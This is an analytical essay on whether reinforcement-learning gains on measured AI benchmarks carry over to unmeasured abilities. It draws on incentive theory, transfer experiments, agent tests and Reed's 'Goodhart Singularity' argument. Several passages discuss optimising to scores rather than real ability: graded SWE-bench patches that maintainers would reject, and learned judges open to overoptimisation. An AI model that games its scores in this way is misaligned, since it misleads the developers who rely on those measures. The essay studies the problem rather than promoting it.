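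Developers are buying RL environments, which are practice settings with tasks and automatic scoring, for particular industries. This would be an odd use of money in a purely deep world. Epoch AI considers it stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is, but notes that developers could still be getting excellent transfer from these environments. Progress could also continue in a contingent world as long as investment lasted, but developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark.

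### The multitask model

Rewarding one task can also worsen performance on another. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employer should pay someone whose job includes several tasks when only some of them can be measured. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores, which the school measures, and encourage curiosity, which it doesn't.

In a simplified version, the teacher puts effort *m* into the measured task and *u* into the unmeasured one. The school pays a bonus *b* for each unit of *m*, and the teacher gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of *u*. The cost of the effort is

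½*m*² + ½*u*² + *kmu*

If *k* is positive, the tasks compete, because effort on one makes extra effort on the other more costly. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other easier. The teacher does best by choosing *m* = (*b* − *k*) / (1 − *k*²) and *u* = (1 − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²), which gives these results:

| | Measured effort, bonus of 1 | Unmeasured effort, bonus of 1 | Measured effort, bonus of 2 | Unmeasured effort, bonus of 2 |
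|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Tasks are independent (*k* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, doubling the bonus triples the effort on test scores and reduces the effort on curiosity to zero. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both tasks may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if the measure is accurate.

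Like the teacher, an AI developer has limited resources, so work on benchmarked tasks competes with work on everything else for staff, computing power and data. But what a model learns from benchmarked tasks can also transfer to other tasks. In a deep world, this transfer would be strong enough to make *k* negative, and optimising the measured tasks would improve the rest. In a contingent world, there would be no transfer to offset the competition for resources.

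### Prediction loss as a route to generality

Pretraining is the best evidence that gains on a measured task carry over to unmeasured ones. Developers trained models to reduce prediction loss, which measures only how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and the resulting models could also translate, summarise, write programs and answer exam questions.

The usual explanation is that good predictions require knowledge of whatever produced the text. Grammar is enough to predict that a time comes after "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at", but predicting 10:15 takes arithmetic. Training rewards anything that improves predictions, so training on a vast amount of varied text should reward many kinds of knowledge and reasoning. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a network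 trained this way is "learning a world model". For the opposite view, it quotes Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

Researchers have tested the link by treating prediction as compression. A program can store text in less space by giving likely words short codes, so a better predictor is a better compressor. A token takes 1 bit to store if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) shows how to convert prediction loss into bits per character by multiplying the average loss per token by the number of tokens per character. At 3 bits per token and 4 characters per token, the result is 0.75 bits per character. This conversion allows comparisons between models that divide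 text into tokens differently.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a nearly linear relationship between bits per character and average benchmark scores in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For individual coding benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.9 and −1. It is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. The 2025 study questions whether the relationship is linear for code. The case for transfer requires only that scores rise as loss falls, so it doesn't depend on whether the relationship is linear.

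A correlation across models can't establish that lowering one model's loss makes it more capable. But developers deliberately lowered loss, and broad ability followed, so the causal evidence is better here than for most correlations between scores.

A more serious objection is that the training text already covered an enormous range of tasks. A model that has learned to predict contracts, computer programs and recipes has had some practice with all three. Its broad ability could come from this broad practice, as in a contingent world. Pretraining would then show that optimising a very broad measure works, but not that gains on a narrow measure spread to other tasks. The models' uneven abilities fit this reading. Sutskever himself has said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to the Yale Review essay, Apple researchers found in 2025 that every model they tested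 did substantially worse on school arithmetic problems when the problems included irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average.

### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

RL after pretraining gives a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model in one field and measure its performance in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics. They trained one copy by RL, rewarding each correct final answer, and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions.

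| Test | Before training | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

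Reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics raised a model's scores on all eight tests from other fields, though one rose by less than a point. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on the same data improved its mathematics almost as much but lowered its scores on six of the eight tests. A developer who tracked only AIME, a mathematics test, would rate the two resulting models almost equally. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) repeated the comparison, again giving both methods the same starting model and data, and also found that RL generalised better.

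The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues summarise it by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80%. Without the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start, the figure would be about 15%. The untrained model may have scored so low on that test partly because it didn't answer in the expected format, and learning a format is a much smaller achievement than learning to plan.

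*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. It compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with the versions they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields used for training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while another gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 did not improve even in their own fields, so they provide little evidence about whether gains transfer. Of the ten that did improve, four also improved elsewhere.

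In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in coding and one in knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. No copy improved significantly overall in the fields it had not trained on, and the mathematics and coding copies got significantly worse. The mathematics copy improved at coding but got worse in the knowledge-based subjects. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

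### Why the results disagree

Whether gains carry over to unmeasured tasks depends partly on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

The team's proposed explanation separates choosing a strategy from executing it. Suppose a model uses strategy A on half of all problems, B on 30% and C on 20%, and always succeeds when it picks a suitable one. Training rewards A and B but never C. In the limiting case of the team's theory, the model stops using C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. Its success rate then rises from 50% to 62.5% on a related task that only A can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that requires C.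 A model that starts with a different mix of strategies will gain and lose on different tasks.

The team compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory would suggest. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also found mixed results. RL on artificial tasks improved models' choice of strategy in mathematics, but the study suggests that models still need training in mathematics to carry it out reliably.

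Transfer also seems to depend on how familiar a task is from pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran RL separately on six fields. Mathematics, coding and science benefited from training in other fields. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reasoning about tables improved much only when the training covered them directly. The team hypothesises that pretraining had already covered the first group well, so almost any RL could bring out abilities the model already had. If so, transfer is weakest on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for general ability.

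The same team found that training on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised the AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on the HumanEval programming tasks from 82.3 to 73.1.

Other pairings give equally mixed results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average score on puzzles from 9.07 to as much as 24.08 but made coding worse. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates lower bounds on accuracy instead of measuring it directly. Judged by those bounds, mathematics was the most useful field to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other fields.

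Transfer is especially weak for agents, which act in an environment over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in one of five environments at a time and tested it in all five.

| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
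| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3 points elsewhere. But skills carried over well within an environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Scores on a private test set from the same environment would therefore have risen sharply, and a developer could easily have mistaken this for a gain in general ability.

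Some losses can be reversed. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. A short final round of mathematics training raised its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. But a developer has to notice a loss before repairing it this way, and that requires a measure of the neglected skill.

The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and gains might carry over more in larger models. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this in the sizes they compared, where gains in the training field grew faster with size than gains outside it. The evidence so far suggests that training on one field often helps related fields, but the effect is uneven and sometimes negative, so developers can't assume that unmeasured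 abilities will also improve.

### Scored and unscored work in AI research

AI research includes measured tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and unmeasured ones, such as choosing a question worth studying or recognising a dead end. Agents have already beaten human experts at some of the measured tasks, such as tuning the training of small language models, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

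To test the unscored part, Kirgis and colleagues obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a table of data has changed in character. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. They could not look up the findings because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

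The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, although most of the colleagues the authors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reasonable initial ideas but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures.

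One would expect this pattern if training had mainly improved the skills that a computer can check. A simpler explanation is that open-ended research is harder than engineering, so even a system with one general ability would master it later. Two papers are also a small sample, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that the work was written by an AI. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores.

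In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compiles results from many benchmarks and argues that, if current trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers in proposing new research directions. He accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend. That trend may not extend to work that is hard to check, which few benchmarks test.

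### Self-improvement inside a data centre

Suppose AI systems did automate AI research, and each generation improved the next by raising its benchmark scores. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the result would only appear to be superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people in every field. His argument has five steps:

1. Skill at most tasks comes only from practising them.
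2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data on which a model could practise.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the data, because AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and because some of the data depends on what people in a market turn out to want.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

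The third step depends on a distinction between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. Code is both, so predicting code is close to programming. For most work, the internet holds advice and commentary rather than records of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the board game Dominion, where Claude writes persuasive strategy advice but is not a strong player.

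For the fourth step, he cites SWE-bench, where he says human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. An isolated system that optimised such a score could not discover this gap. He also argues about markets that customers reveal what they value by what they buy, so even a perfect simulator would lack that information before a product exists.

Reed does not claim that superintelligence is impossible, and he calls some of his reasoning speculative. He also treats the lack of convincing evidence that RL generalises as a reason to think that it doesn't. The experiments above give mixed evidence, since RL on mathematics sometimes improved performance in several other fields.

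The best reply is that improvement does need a signal, but the signal will not be scarce. People already use AI companies' models for real work, and each failed program or abandoned answer can show the companies what to fix. Reed concedes that companies are their own customers for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, and that they could build factories or other businesses to collect data. These concessions fit his conclusion that progress depends on contact with the world, but they weaken the claim that progress will be slow, at least for work that gives quick results.

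Developers can also train on a wider range of tasks. Xi and colleagues found that training in a mix of environments produced better all-round agents than training in one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on all six of their fields together, and these models outperformed comparable ones trained on a narrower range. But most of the 17 tests came from the fields used in training. On the two that did not, the 7-billion-parameter model did not beat its best rival, while the 32-billion-parameter model won by 0.2 and 5.5 points. The results are stronger evidence that broad training helps in the fields it covers than that it helps in others.

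Finally, a model can learn to judge work that has no answer key. Cheng, Hao and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether answers to open-ended science questions matched a reference answer, and used its verdicts as rewards. In the research trial, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers in the trial were bad, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer can recognise quality or would reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge could drive rapid progress through RL. A learned judge is also open to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, so developers would have to keep checking its verdicts against experts or practical results. Those results can arrive within minutes in software, but may take years for a new drug or a business strategy.
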